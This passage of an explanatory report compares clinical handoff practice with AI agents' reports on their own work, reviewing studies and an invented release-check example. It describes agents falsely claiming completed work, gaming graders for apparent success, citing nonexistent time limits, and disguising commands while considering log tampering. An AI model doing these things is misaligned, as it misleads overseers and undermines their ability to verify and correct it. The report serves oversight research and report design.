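3. The sender compares this with what they meant.
4. The sender corrects or confirms it: "No, fifteen. One five."

If the receiver had just said "OK", the sender would have had nothing to compare with the original message. Yet *The use of specific coordination behaviours to manage information processing*, a study of trauma teams, reports that most confirmations were a plain "yes" or "OK". Senders can't easily judge whether a message was understood. The interns in Chicago, for example, overestimated how much their colleagues had understood.

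The clearest evidence for read-back comes from telephoned laboratory results. In *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues (2004) tested it at three health care organizations, where laboratory staff asked the person they had phoned to repeat each critical result. Read-back exposed 29 errors in 822 calls (3.5 percent), including 6 in 95 calls to physicians. Asking and repeating took an average of 12.8 seconds per call, or about six minutes for each error corrected. The abstract doesn't report how many of the errors would have harmed a patient.

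HealthDay's *Repeat After Me* describes a test on ward rounds at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, where a senior doctor gave orders aloud and a resident typed them into a computer. The team found errors in 9.1 percent of 70 orders, including two with the wrong drug. Residents then began reading each order back before entering it, and the team found no errors in 75 orders. That drop is probably too large to be chance, but the residents may also have taken more care because they knew someone was checking.

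People also seem to remember what they read back. In 88 simulated emergencies, nurses and anesthetic assistants had information about a patient that the anesthetist they called did not have. Researchers noted how the anesthetist responded each time someone mentioned an item. Anesthetists were 8.27 times as likely to know an item if they had read it back as if they had said nothing, and 3.16 times as likely if they had made some other spoken response. These are probably odds ratios, which can make a difference look larger than percentages would. The anesthetists also chose what to repeat, so they may have repeated the items they were already paying most attention to.

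### How often receivers restate the message

Receivers often skip read-back unless they have been trained. Observers recorded it in only 17 percent of 48 handoffs between doctors at an academic hospital. Three recent audits at hospitals in Sudan measured read-back before and after I-PASS training. The newest, *Impact of I-PASS handover training on compliance and communication quality* (Omer, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 13 doctors about handoffs from the emergency department before training and again about a week after it.

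| Audit | Source of the figures | Receiver restated the message before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osman and colleagues | 197 observed handoffs | 37.8% | 2.7%, then 88.4% after further training |
| Osman Ahmed and colleagues | 105 observed handoffs | 67% | 96% |
| Omer and colleagues | Questionnaires from 13 doctors | 53.8% | 100% |

In the audit by Osman and colleagues, the first workshops improved the sender's part of the handoff, but the receiver's part got worse. The share of handoffs with a summary statement rose from 10.8 to 93.2 percent, while receivers restated the message in only 2 of 74 handoffs, down from 14 of 37. The researchers suggest that junior doctors hesitated to question a senior's instructions or repeat them back. Receivers may also have felt less need to respond because the handoffs were fuller, though the audit didn't test this.

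The high figures after training are weak evidence that receivers did the step well. Osman Ahmed and colleagues didn't grade accuracy, and in the Argentine trial it became routine without any measurable fall in harm.

The sender of a written report may not know whether anyone has read it. In *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital*, staff used the written form 45 percent of the time and stopped when the pilot ended. Some doctors suspected that the night staff weren't reading it, and one found that colleagues hadn't carried out the recommendations. Several preferred chat messages, where they could see a reply. Similarly, when an overseer accepts an agent's work without comment, the agent can't tell whether the overseer has read the open items.

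### Questions that require new evidence

Read-back can still help an overseer who has misread an accurate report. If an agent marks a login fix "done, not checked" and the overseer replies, "So it's safe to release," the agent can answer that it hasn't tested the fix.

A question can catch more than a read-back if the answer has to include something new.

| Overseer's response | Example | What it can catch |
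|---|---|---|
| Read-back | "So you reviewed all 60 files?" | The overseer's misreading of the report |
| Yes-or-no question | "Are you sure you read every file?" | A false claim, if the agent corrects it when asked |
| Request for a record | "Compare the folder with your tool calls. Which files did you not open?" | A gap that the transcript shows |
| Question to another source | "How many matching documents does the database hold?" | A gap that the agent's tools hid from it |

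The agent's answer to "Which files did you not open?" may be false, like many of the reports in OverclaimBench. But an answer such as "none" or "the last 20" is specific enough to check against the transcript.

Yang and colleagues suggest questions for deciding whether to accept a report, such as which required outcomes and conditions the agent has established. In one of their cases, a user wanted people to choose a domain from a dropdown list. The agent changed a form, the software built without errors, and the agent reported, "All changes are in place." But separate controls on the same page still had text boxes. Asking "Which other controls on this page accept a domain?" could have prompted the agent to check them.

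In another case, an agent reported adding an explanatory tooltip in seven places. In one of them, a button on a chart, it had imported the tooltip code but never displayed the tooltip. If the user had asked for the line that displayed the tooltip in each place, the agent could have shown only six lines.

An agent can't reliably answer even a good question if it never received the information it needs. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an agent searching an archive in which 4,772 documents matched the request. Its search tool returned at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". If the user had asked which matching documents it hadn't opened, the agent could have sincerely answered "none". When the researchers rewrote misleading tool outputs to include the missing information, unsupported claims about search coverage, totals and estimated values fell by 62 to 92 percentage points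 across 1,200 runs. The new wording also told the agents how to behave, so the added information may not account for the whole improvement.

Clinicians ask questions much more readily than they restate what they have heard. In the Geneva simulation by Huber and colleagues, all 30 doctors asked questions about the handoffs they received, but only one restated any part of a handoff. *Handover patterns* reports about four questions per handover in intensive care, and only 2 of 40 handovers had none. However, questions can come late. According to *Medical handovers*, incoming physicians rarely took an active part until near the end, when the conversation turned to tasks and questions.

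A receiver who asks more questions may not be listening better. In *A tailored e-learning program to improve handover*, researchers trained ambulance crews in a structured format but not the emergency staff who received their patients. After the training, the staff asked questions in more handovers. The researchers couldn't tell whether the questions clarified the handover or showed that staff hadn't been listening.

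The content of questions probably matters more than their number. The title question of *Anybody on this list that you're more worried about?* (O'Brien, Flanagan and colleagues, 2016) calls for a judgment that a written patient list may not include. An overseer could similarly ask an agent which claim in its report has the least evidence. These clinical studies mostly describe how people ask questions, so they don't show how often a question exposes a false statement.

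### What it costs to pursue a false claim

A false claim usually takes several exchanges to resolve once a user challenges it. Yang and colleagues traced up to 286 cases from the first disputed report to the last work on the problem.

| Follow-up | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35.19 | 19 | 85.80 |
| Recorded agent time | 12.71 minutes | 5.57 minutes | 32.31 minutes |

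The averages are well above the medians because a few cases took much longer than the rest. The recorded time leaves out the gaps between the agent's output and the user's next message, when the user would have been reading, testing and deciding what to ask, so it doesn't show how much time users spent.

Users had already caught every false claim in these cases, so the figures don't show how much work it takes to find one or what happens when nobody does. A user who never discovers that a fix is missing spends no time on follow-up but may release faulty software.

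Following up also seems to frustrate users. An AI model labeled 40.28 percent of users' messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90 percent of messages from other sessions. Excluding the messages that first challenged a claim, the figure was still 30.71 percent. Some of this frustration was probably about software that still didn't work.

Watching the agent throughout also takes a lot of time. One Reddit user in the study by Mittal and colleagues said that babysitting most of an agent's actions made the work take several times longer than doing it alone. Users in that study reported three other kinds of failure more often than false accounts of the agent's actions: running on without progress (15.4 percent of failures), ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0 percent) and departing from the expected course or an agreed plan (11.5 percent). A truthful final report would disclose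 these failures, but by then the agent might already have wasted hours or changed something it shouldn't have.

People also recall these failures better when given a specific prompt. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to describe a time an agent had failed them, only 36 gave a specific example of this kind of failure. None mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but when the researchers described it to 16 of them, 13 said they had experienced it. Recalling a past failure is different from spotting an error in a new report, but the result is still a reason to ask an overseer "Did the agent change anything outside the task?" and not just "Did anything go wrong?"

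After agents misreported their work, users tended to check it themselves. One participant made a habit of reviewing the code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### What people notice when they review an agent's work

Few people check everything an agent does. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking agents' work and relying on rules of thumb. It also cites a study of four software engineers whose engagement declined as the task went on. In clinical handoffs, distraction also matters. In a simulation of hospital emergencies, people who received a structured handover away from the commotion remembered significantly more of what they were told.

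*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people review an agent that uses a web browser. First, 12 employees of a large technology company gave the agent three jobs at once. They could read a description of each step and look at screenshots, but the final result was still wrong in 1 of 9 completed pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices.

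In the failed pizza order, the participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. In six of the aquarium comparisons, the agent estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three participants noticed. Participants also found the logs long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

The researchers then tried three shorter ways to present finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a specification. The specification listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. Twelve participants, most of them from the earlier study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

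| Layout | Correct judgments when the agent was wrong | Correct judgments when the agent was right | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each layout had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the differences. But the participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible plan can still go wrong at one step, and a chart of the plan doesn't make that step stand out.

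Visible evidence could mislead people too. One participant trusted the agent too readily, explaining that the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Others missed information because they didn't open every screenshot.

The requirements list had a more basic weakness. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's own record, and they checked off any requirement recorded as met, even if the agent hadn't met it. A check mark could therefore repeat a false claim in a more convincing form, and so could an unverified status in a work report.

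In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the requirements and assumptions into a new interface and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was 0.85 standard deviations higher. The study is too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

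*From Watching to Steering* (2026) reports a better result for a visual display of coding agents' steps. Twenty people answered ten questions about recorded sessions, half of which appeared in the new display and half in the agent's ordinary log. The display helped people understand what the agent had done and locate errors more accurately and quickly.

The difference may arise because participants who were asked where an error occurred already knew there was one, whereas those reviewing the browser agent had to decide whether anything was wrong. If so, a clear layout helps most when the reader already has a question in mind. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also used different agents and tasks.

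Structure can still help by making missing information visible. One participant ranked the requirements list first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two layouts gave an impression of confidence. Two participants used the list of assumptions to find errors. But some found the list hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other layouts.

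None of this shows how long a report should be, because the layouts differed in content as well as length.

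## Training and incentives: why a format alone does not make a report true

A format specifies what a report should cover, but it doesn't give the writer a reason to be truthful. Clinicians mostly want the next clinician to have the facts, and the I-PASS program added training and supervision to make the format a habit. Agents' training, by contrast, may have rewarded reports that looked successful whether or not they were true. OpenAI has reduced false claims in some of its own tests by rewarding models for admitting failure, but three of its later models still misled the reader in 93.6 percent of the OverclaimBench reviews they left incomplete.

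### What came with the I-PASS headings

The nine hospitals in the main I-PASS study adopted much more than five headings. According to AHRQ, the program also included:

- a two-hour workshop, part of which taught general teamwork methods
- a one-hour session of role-play and simulation
- a computer module for independent study
- training for the senior doctors who supervised residents
- forms that senior doctors used to observe handoffs and give feedback
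- a campaign to change the hospitals' culture.

The hospitals introduced all of this together, and the I-PASS studies compared the whole program with ordinary handoffs, so nobody can tell how much of the fall in errors came from the headings. To find out, researchers would have to give some wards only the headings and others the headings with the training.

Comparing I-PASS with the earlier SIGNOUT? program also doesn't show how much the training for senior doctors, observation forms and campaign contributed. SIGNOUT? had none of these, yet errors fell by 46 percent, twice the 23 percent fall with I-PASS. But the two SIGNOUT? wards started with more errors, and they also changed where handoffs took place and who took part, which may have mattered more than either program's headings.

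In the SIGNOUT? study, written handoffs improved on both wards, but much more on the one with a computerized handoff tool. Software that shows writers the headings may therefore make reports more complete, though the two wards may have differed in many other ways.

Learning a format in a classroom also doesn't guarantee that people will use it at work. A 2021 review of SBAR by Lo and colleagues, which AHRQ summarizes, covered 28 controlled studies of how closely people followed the format after training. All of the large improvements came from classrooms, while studies on wards found small to moderate ones. People in a classroom practice on a prepared case while an instructor watches, but on a ward they may have ten patients and a ringing phone. Lo and colleagues conclude that hospitals need to keep monitoring how staff use SBAR after they introduce it.

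A newer survey also suggests that follow-up matters. Kim (2026), in *When teamwork is not enough*, analyzed staff ratings from 394 hospital units. Units with better teamwork ratings also rated their handoffs higher, and this link was somewhat stronger in units that reviewed their problems and tested changes. For each additional point in the teamwork rating, the handoff rating was 0.46 points higher in units that did a lot of this and 0.37 higher in units that did little. The survey collected opinions at one time, so it can't show that reviewing problems improved the handoffs. Staff who like their unit may rate everything about it highly.

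### Haste, rewards and plain error

Clinicians usually omit information because they are in a hurry, forget it or assume that a colleague already knows it. The missing heparin dose probably resulted from such an assumption. A doctor who forgets to mention a pending scan gains nothing from the omission, so a reminder and some practice can help.

Clinicians have incentives too. In Copenhagen, nurses ticked far more items on the surgical checklist than video showed the teams covering, and a fully ticked form satisfies anyone who audits only the forms. Agents may face similar pressure to make a report look complete throughout their training.

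Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If the grader can't tell whether a report is true, an agent that opened 40 of 60 files and reports "I reviewed all 60 files" gets the same score as one that opened all 60. An agent that admits it opened only 40 may score lower than both.

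Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations for the false claims in OverclaimBench:

- Specification gaming: the agent learned to satisfy the grader without doing what the grader was supposed to reward. In training, false reports of success sometimes earned high scores, so the model learned to write them.
- Goal misgeneralization: the agent learned the wrong goal from training that never exposed the mistake. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did what it reported, nothing taught it the difference between finishing the work and saying so. The difference appeared only when it met a longer task.

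Smyth and colleagues tested neither explanation. A developer could check its own training records, which should contain many rewarded false reports if gaming is responsible and few if misgeneralization is. The developer would need a grader that checks the work to fix gaming, and training tasks that agents often fail to finish to fix misgeneralization.

Under both explanations, false claims should be more common on long or difficult tasks, where doing the work takes much more effort than claiming to have done it. The higher rate on AppWorld's easiest tasks doesn't fit this well, so effort is probably not the whole explanation.

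There is better evidence that some models respond to what they think the grader wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gave versions of OpenAI's o3 line of models opposite beliefs about their grader. Some believed it rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and others believed the reverse. In a coding task that tempted the model to break a promise, a version from late in training broke it only 9 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. These beliefs affected its behavior more than they affected an earlier version's, and the same pattern appeared in a task that tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator. If other agents behave this way, asking for honesty in a report template may do little unless the agent expects someone to check.

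Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar problem from everyday use in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on hard tasks whose results were difficult to check. He thinks these models seek "apparent success", meaning they try to look as if they did well. He thinks this probably comes from a mix of learned habits rather than a deliberate plan, and he suspects the main cause is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks.

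He tried to fix this with a format. Opus 4.5 often stopped early and reported that it had finished, so he gave it a checklist to complete before stopping. He also set up software that would not let it stop until it wrote a sentence stating that it had finished the task and the whole checklist. The model sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. When a reviewing agent pointed out missing work, Opus 4.5 cited time limits that did not exist. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the model spent too long on the steps. A shorter checklist worked better when another agent reviewed the work separately.

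Plain error could explain some of this. After hundreds of tool calls, an agent can lose track of which files it opened, or it can rely on a subagent's incorrect report. Greenblatt says he often can't tell whether a model was misleading him or just wasn't capable enough. When he asked directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically admitted immediately that it hadn't. The model may have had this information all along, or his question may have prompted it to check.

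In the robot experiment by Lyu and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude Opus systems falsely claimed success far more often than they wrongly reported failure. Forgetfulness alone would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result, because forgetful agents should also sometimes report finished work as unfinished. Overconfidence could produce it, though, and an overconfident agent may believe what it reports.

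The choice of format depends on why reports are inaccurate. A required list of unopened files may prompt an agent that has lost track to check its records, but an agent that has learned to look successful may just write "none" even if it skipped some.

### Rewarding agents for admitting failure

OpenAI tried to change the incentive after o3 made false claims about its actions and about finishing tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how the company gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded it for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. The tasks came in three kinds:

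- coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not remove, such as missing network access
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, that OpenAI had disabled or made return errors
- requests with something important missing, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

GPT-5 Thinking gave far fewer deceptive answers than o3 in tests of similar situations.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
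|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% deceptive | 17% deceptive |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% deceptive | 11% deceptive |
| Questions about missing images | 87% deceptive | 9% deceptive |

GPT-5 Thinking also did better than o3 on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that a model should decline to answer, recognizing 53 percent of them compared with o3's 44 percent. In conversations representative of ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 2.1 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's responses and 4.8 percent of o3's. The monitor had a precision of 81 percent and a recall of 84 percent.

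These are large improvements, but the three tests in the table closely resemble the training tasks. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new rewards may not account for the whole change.

The later GPT-5.6 models did much worse on OverclaimBench. Smyth and colleagues report that the models explicitly claimed a complete review in 48.4 percent of their 219 incomplete runs, and that 93.6 percent of the 219 were misleading once omissions are counted. This may be because OpenAI's training used tasks the model could not complete, while the OverclaimBench tasks were possible. A model could learn to report that a task is impossible without learning to report that it stopped early on a task it could have finished. Smyth and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 without this training to compare, so they cannot rule out that its reports would have been even worse without the training.

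OpenAI has since gone further. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that the company is changing its training graders to credit a model when it recognizes that a task is broken, asks what the user meant or stops safely instead of continuing.

### How agents could exploit these rewards

If an agent earns a reward for saying that a task is impossible, it has a reason to say so about tasks it could have finished. The developer can check some of these statements and withhold the reward for false ones, but Hochberg shows with a mathematical model that the balance is hard to get right.

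Suppose a finished task pays 1 and the honest work costs 0.1. A well-hidden false claim of success pays 0.8 on average, allowing for the effort and the risk that a monitor catches it. A statement that the task is impossible pays 0.9, and the developer checks a fifth of these statements. If w is the probability that the task really is impossible, the agent can expect

honest work: 0.9(1 − w)

statement that the task is impossible: 0.9[1 − 0.2(1 − w)]

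The best choice depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the task is impossible.

| Chance that the task is impossible | Honest work | Hidden false claim | "This task is impossible" | What pays best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Honest work |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.76 | Hidden false claim |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.83 | Saying it is impossible |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Saying it is impossible |

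In the 60 percent row, the agent gives up on every task, although it could have finished 40 percent of them. Checking every statement would stop that, but then a hidden false claim would earn the highest reward in that row. Checking none would make giving up the best choice in all four rows. The developer also can't easily find the right checking rate, because it depends on how many false claims the monitor misses.

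Punishing false claims has a similar problem. If a monitor catches blatant false claims more often than subtle ones, a penalty gives the agent a reason to switch to subtle ones whenever the penalty avoided outweighs the extra effort. A checker such as FaithDetector can't detect undisclosed gaps, so a developer who used it to set penalties might teach agents to leave gaps out of their reports.

Hochberg finds it safer to remove the reward for false claims altogether, whether or not a monitor catches them. For example, a grader could score the state of the database and ignore what the agent says about it. But developers can fix only the flaws they find. Timing may also matter. In simulations of a small network, a reward for honest reports often failed to replace hidden cheating when it was introduced with the penalty, but nearly always worked when it was there from the start. Nobody has tested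 the model's predictions by training a real agent.

But real models can learn to admit too much. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small models to judge whether a program was correct. Answering "correct" earned a fixed reward with no check. To answer "buggy", a model had to include an input that made the program fail, and it earned a reward only if a checker confirmed the failure. Answering "correct" for a buggy program is therefore a bluff, much like an unchecked "done".

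As a rule of thumb, a model stays honest if the reward for a confirmed bug, multiplied by the chance of finding one, is larger than the reward for the bluff. If a model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the reward for a confirmed bug is 1, the reward for the bluff must be less than 0.7. None of the runs that met this condition ended with the model mostly bluffing. But when the expected reward for finding a bug was three times the reward for the bluff, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer that rewards admissions of failure too heavily could similarly end up with agents that report finished work as unfinished.

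The check also helped some models near the threshold, which learned to find bugs more reliably and became honest again. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded models at random instead, with the same average reward at the start, the models below the threshold ended up bluffing, because getting better at finding bugs did not increase their reward.

### Confessions

OpenAI's "confessions" method, introduced in December 2025, separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the work. After the model gives its main answer, a system message prompts it to write a second report, the confession. This lists the objectives the answer should have met, whether the answer met each one and why, and any uncertainties and judgment calls. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep its reward for cheating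 and earn another for admitting it.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect this to work even when a model can fool the grader. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task and a 50 percent chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also have a 50 percent chance of fooling the grader. But an honest confession can identify exactly how the code tricks the tests, which is easy to verify. If the grader accepts such confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average than lying.

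They tested this by training a model against a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with specified numbers of words, and it learned to fool the grader by adding labels such as "(12)" to sentences that did not have that many words. The grader became worse at spotting these failures in the main answer. Although the same grader also scored the confessions, their accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. In one confession, the model marked the word-count objective as not met and noted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

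In other tests, confession training made models more likely to admit that a particular kind of misbehavior had caused them to miss an objective. Before training, they were more often unsure whether it had happened, so they may have become better at analyzing their own work without becoming more honest. Confessions appeared to get worse on one test, in which models deliberately answered badly to avoid a consequence of scoring well. Most of the models in those cases admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explain why.

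Confessions have weaknesses that matter for work reports. Barak and colleagues found that models failed to confess more often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally, so an agent that wrongly believes it read every file may not confess that it missed some. A model can also answer honestly about the listed objectives and miss a problem that nobody asked about. The overseer also has to see the confession, because the main report can still be false.

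The rewards for the main answer and the confession could also stop being separate. If a developer began to penalize the main answer for what the confession disclosed, training would again reward the model for hiding that information. The same could happen less directly if overseers rejected work because of confessions and the developer then trained on those rejections.

A grader that rewards admissions too readily could encourage false ones, and some models make false confessions even without such a reward. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a test in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct admitted to four traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 percent. An overseer who received many false confessions might start to ignore the true ones.

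*Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on after the main model has finished. Training the adapter can't change the main model, so developers can make the reporter as cautious as they like, but the agent's own report won't become any more accurate. The paper also describes self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit factual mistakes in its answers to simple questions. Models trained this way also became more willing to admit to hidden goals, which suggests that honesty can extend beyond the cases used in training. Neither result shows that an agent will disclose the files it skipped.

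### Transcripts, reruns and readers

One big advantage of agents over clinicians is that they leave a transcript. Researchers had to install cameras to find out what happened in an operating room, but an overseer can usually find out which files an agent opened by searching a log.

The log needs protection, though. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that the scorer would audit their transcripts. Hochberg reports that they considered ways to tamper with the record and disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts that investigators examined. OpenAI found no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is a good reason to keep a copy of the log that the agent can't change.

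A transcript is also better at showing what an agent did than why. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning misbehavior is harder to detect from its reasoning and actions. This could make it harder to tell an honest mistake from an attempt to mislead, but a list of opened files would be as useful as before.

A developer can also give the same agent the same task twice with different report formats, whereas a hospital can't replay a night with the same patients and a different handoff. This lets the developer separate the effect of a format from the effect of training, which wasn't possible in the I-PASS studies. A second run is less useful for checking the first, because the agent may have the same bad habit in both. Greenblatt found that even separate reviewing agents often believed another agent's exaggerated account unless he told them which kind of cheating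 to look for.

Probably the most important disadvantage is that the reader of an agent's report may never learn it was false. A night doctor who discovers during the shift that a handoff was wrong can complain to the colleague who gave it. If an overseer accepts an agent's work and never looks at it again, the developer doesn't find out that there is a problem to fix. If the overseer's approval is used in later training, it may even reward the false report.

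## A complete status report, worked through, and how to test it

No published experiment appears to have tested I-PASS or SBAR on agents' reports about their own work. In the closest one, a four-field form cut false claims of success from 22.8 to 0.8 percent. But every task in that experiment had already visibly failed, so the agents didn't have to work out what they had missed. No one has yet tested whether such a form also helps overseers reject false claims.

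### The closest tests

Most research that combines AI with SBAR is about clinical notes. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), for example, trained models to spot missing items in synthetic SBAR notes.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a form directly on agents in *Failure-Transparent Agents*. They gave six models 100 short tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a test program had crashed. Each model received the request and the failure, then wrote its reply. In most tasks, the user also pressured the model, such as by demanding a choice between options or asking it to hide the failure.

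Each model answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The first asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed. The third required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| Share of replies | Ordinary request | Honesty instruction | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
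| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful to the user | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

With the honesty instruction, the rate of false success still ranged from 0.5 to 20.5 percent across the models. With the four fields, no model exceeded 2 percent.

This is the best evidence that a form can change what agents write. But the experiment included no successful tasks, so a model that answered "blocked" every time would have made no false claims, and the results don't show whether the form makes agents deny finished work. The form also had its own wording and rules, so the status field alone may not explain the result. The scorers could also tell from the headings which replies used the form.

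Misleading reports were still common in OverclaimBench, although its prompts asked about scope. One likely reason for the difference is that a tool crash is directly visible to the model, while an agent that skipped some of 240 files has to compare the folder with its own history to find out which ones it missed. If so, a form helps agents disclose failures they have noticed much more than it helps them disclose gaps they haven't noticed.

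Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured how much a reader can learn from agents' reports. They wrote questions about what had happened in 37 programming tasks and had an AI model answer them. The model recovered 52.0 percent of the information from the reports and 92.7 percent from the full record.

They then added different kinds of summary to the reports. Readers recovered 3.1 percent of the details they couldn't infer from elsewhere with an ordinary summary, 28.1 percent with a structured one, and 60.2 percent with one aimed at the kinds of information that reports most often lose. But the structured summaries were about twice as long as the ordinary ones, and the targeted ones more than three times as long. With a targeted summary of roughly ordinary length, readers recovered only 11.0 percent. When the researchers rewrote whole reports at matched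 lengths, targeting gave no detectable advantage.

Structure also helps somewhat when one agent takes over another's unfinished work. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, compared a structured note listing facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work with an equally long extract from the end of the transcript. In 739 tasks, all six receiving models met every requirement more often with the note. GPT-5.4, for example, improved from 44.7 to 52.1 percent. But the average score of one of the six, Kimi K2, fell from 82.8 to 79.5.

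The end of a transcript can leave out early decisions, so the note may have helped because it contained the right information, regardless of its layout. Every model did even better with the full history.

A form can also do harm if its contents are wrong. Wang, Goyal and colleagues studied in *Facts Without Rules* (2026) whether restrictions such as "for the scheduler only" survive when one agent summarizes a conversation for another. In two of three models, a form with separate typed fields preserved the restrictions less well than free text did. In a later test, the researchers filled in a field listing who could see each fact. GPT-5-mini disclosed restricted information in 0 of 48 cases when the field was correct, and in 44 of 48 when they reversed its contents.

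### A release check, reported two ways

In this invented example, an overseer asks an agent to check whether version 3.4 of a ticket-booking service is ready for release. The release has 12 requirements, including a security review of all 40 source files. The agent finishes and checks eight requirements, partly finishes two, can't do one because it lacks a credential, and never starts the last. It opens 31 of the files.

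A typical free-form report might read:

"All checks complete. I reviewed the code, all 318 tests pass and the service is healthy. Version 3.4 is ready to ship."

The statements about the tests and the service are true, which makes the rest easier to believe. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a similar real exchange, in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables of results alongside three unsupported claims about a paper's structure, with no obvious change in tone.

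The structured report starts with what the overseer has to decide:

- Overall status: not ready. Of 12 requirements, 8 are done and checked, 2 are partly done, 1 is blocked and 1 is not started.
- Question for you: which of the four unfinished requirements, if any, are you willing to release without?
- Files not opened: 9 of 40. These are all six files in the payments folder and all three in the exports folder.
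- Doubt: I assumed that a refund covers the ticket price but not the €2 booking fee. Compare the refund at step 38 with your refund policy. If customers should get the fee back, hold the release, because every refund will be €2 short.

| Open requirement | Status | What remains | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A payment works on the bank's test system | Blocked | Supply the test credential by Wednesday so that I can run the payment test | Payments lead |
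| The team can return to version 3.3 | Not started, because I left it until after the payment test | Rehearse the return before Thursday's release | Operations engineer |
| Security review of the source files | Partly done, 31 of 40 files opened | Read the other nine | Agent |
| Administrator guide is up to date | Partly done, 5 of 7 pages | Update the pages on refunds and exports | Agent |

| Requirement done and checked | Check and result | Record |
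|---|---|---|
| The service builds from a clean copy | Build finished without errors | Step 12 |
| The automated tests pass | 318 of 318 passed on version 3.4 | Step 19 |
| The test server runs the new version | Server reported version 3.4 | Step 23 |
| Customers can log in | Right password worked, wrong one failed | Step 27 |
| Each purchase sends one confirmation email | Three simulated purchases, three emails | Step 34 |
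| Refunds return the right amount | A €50 ticket with a €2 fee returned €50 | Step 38 |
| Existing bookings still open | All 1,200 bookings in the test copy opened | Step 45 |
| Outside packages have no known serious security faults | Scan of 64 packages found none | Step 49 |

Each step number links to the command and its output in the transcript.

The overseer can now see that the agent neither read the payment code nor tested a payment, which the free-form report does not indicate.

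The overseer should probably spend more time checking the eight finished requirements than the four open ones. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build or improve other agents, compared final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

### What each field is worth

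In this table, "trial" means researchers compared results with and without something like the field. "Observation" means they saw the problem the field addresses, or saw something similar work, without making that comparison. "Inference" means the case for the field rests on reasoning.

| Field | Error it exposes | Best support | How an agent could fill it in falsely | Who should fill it in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
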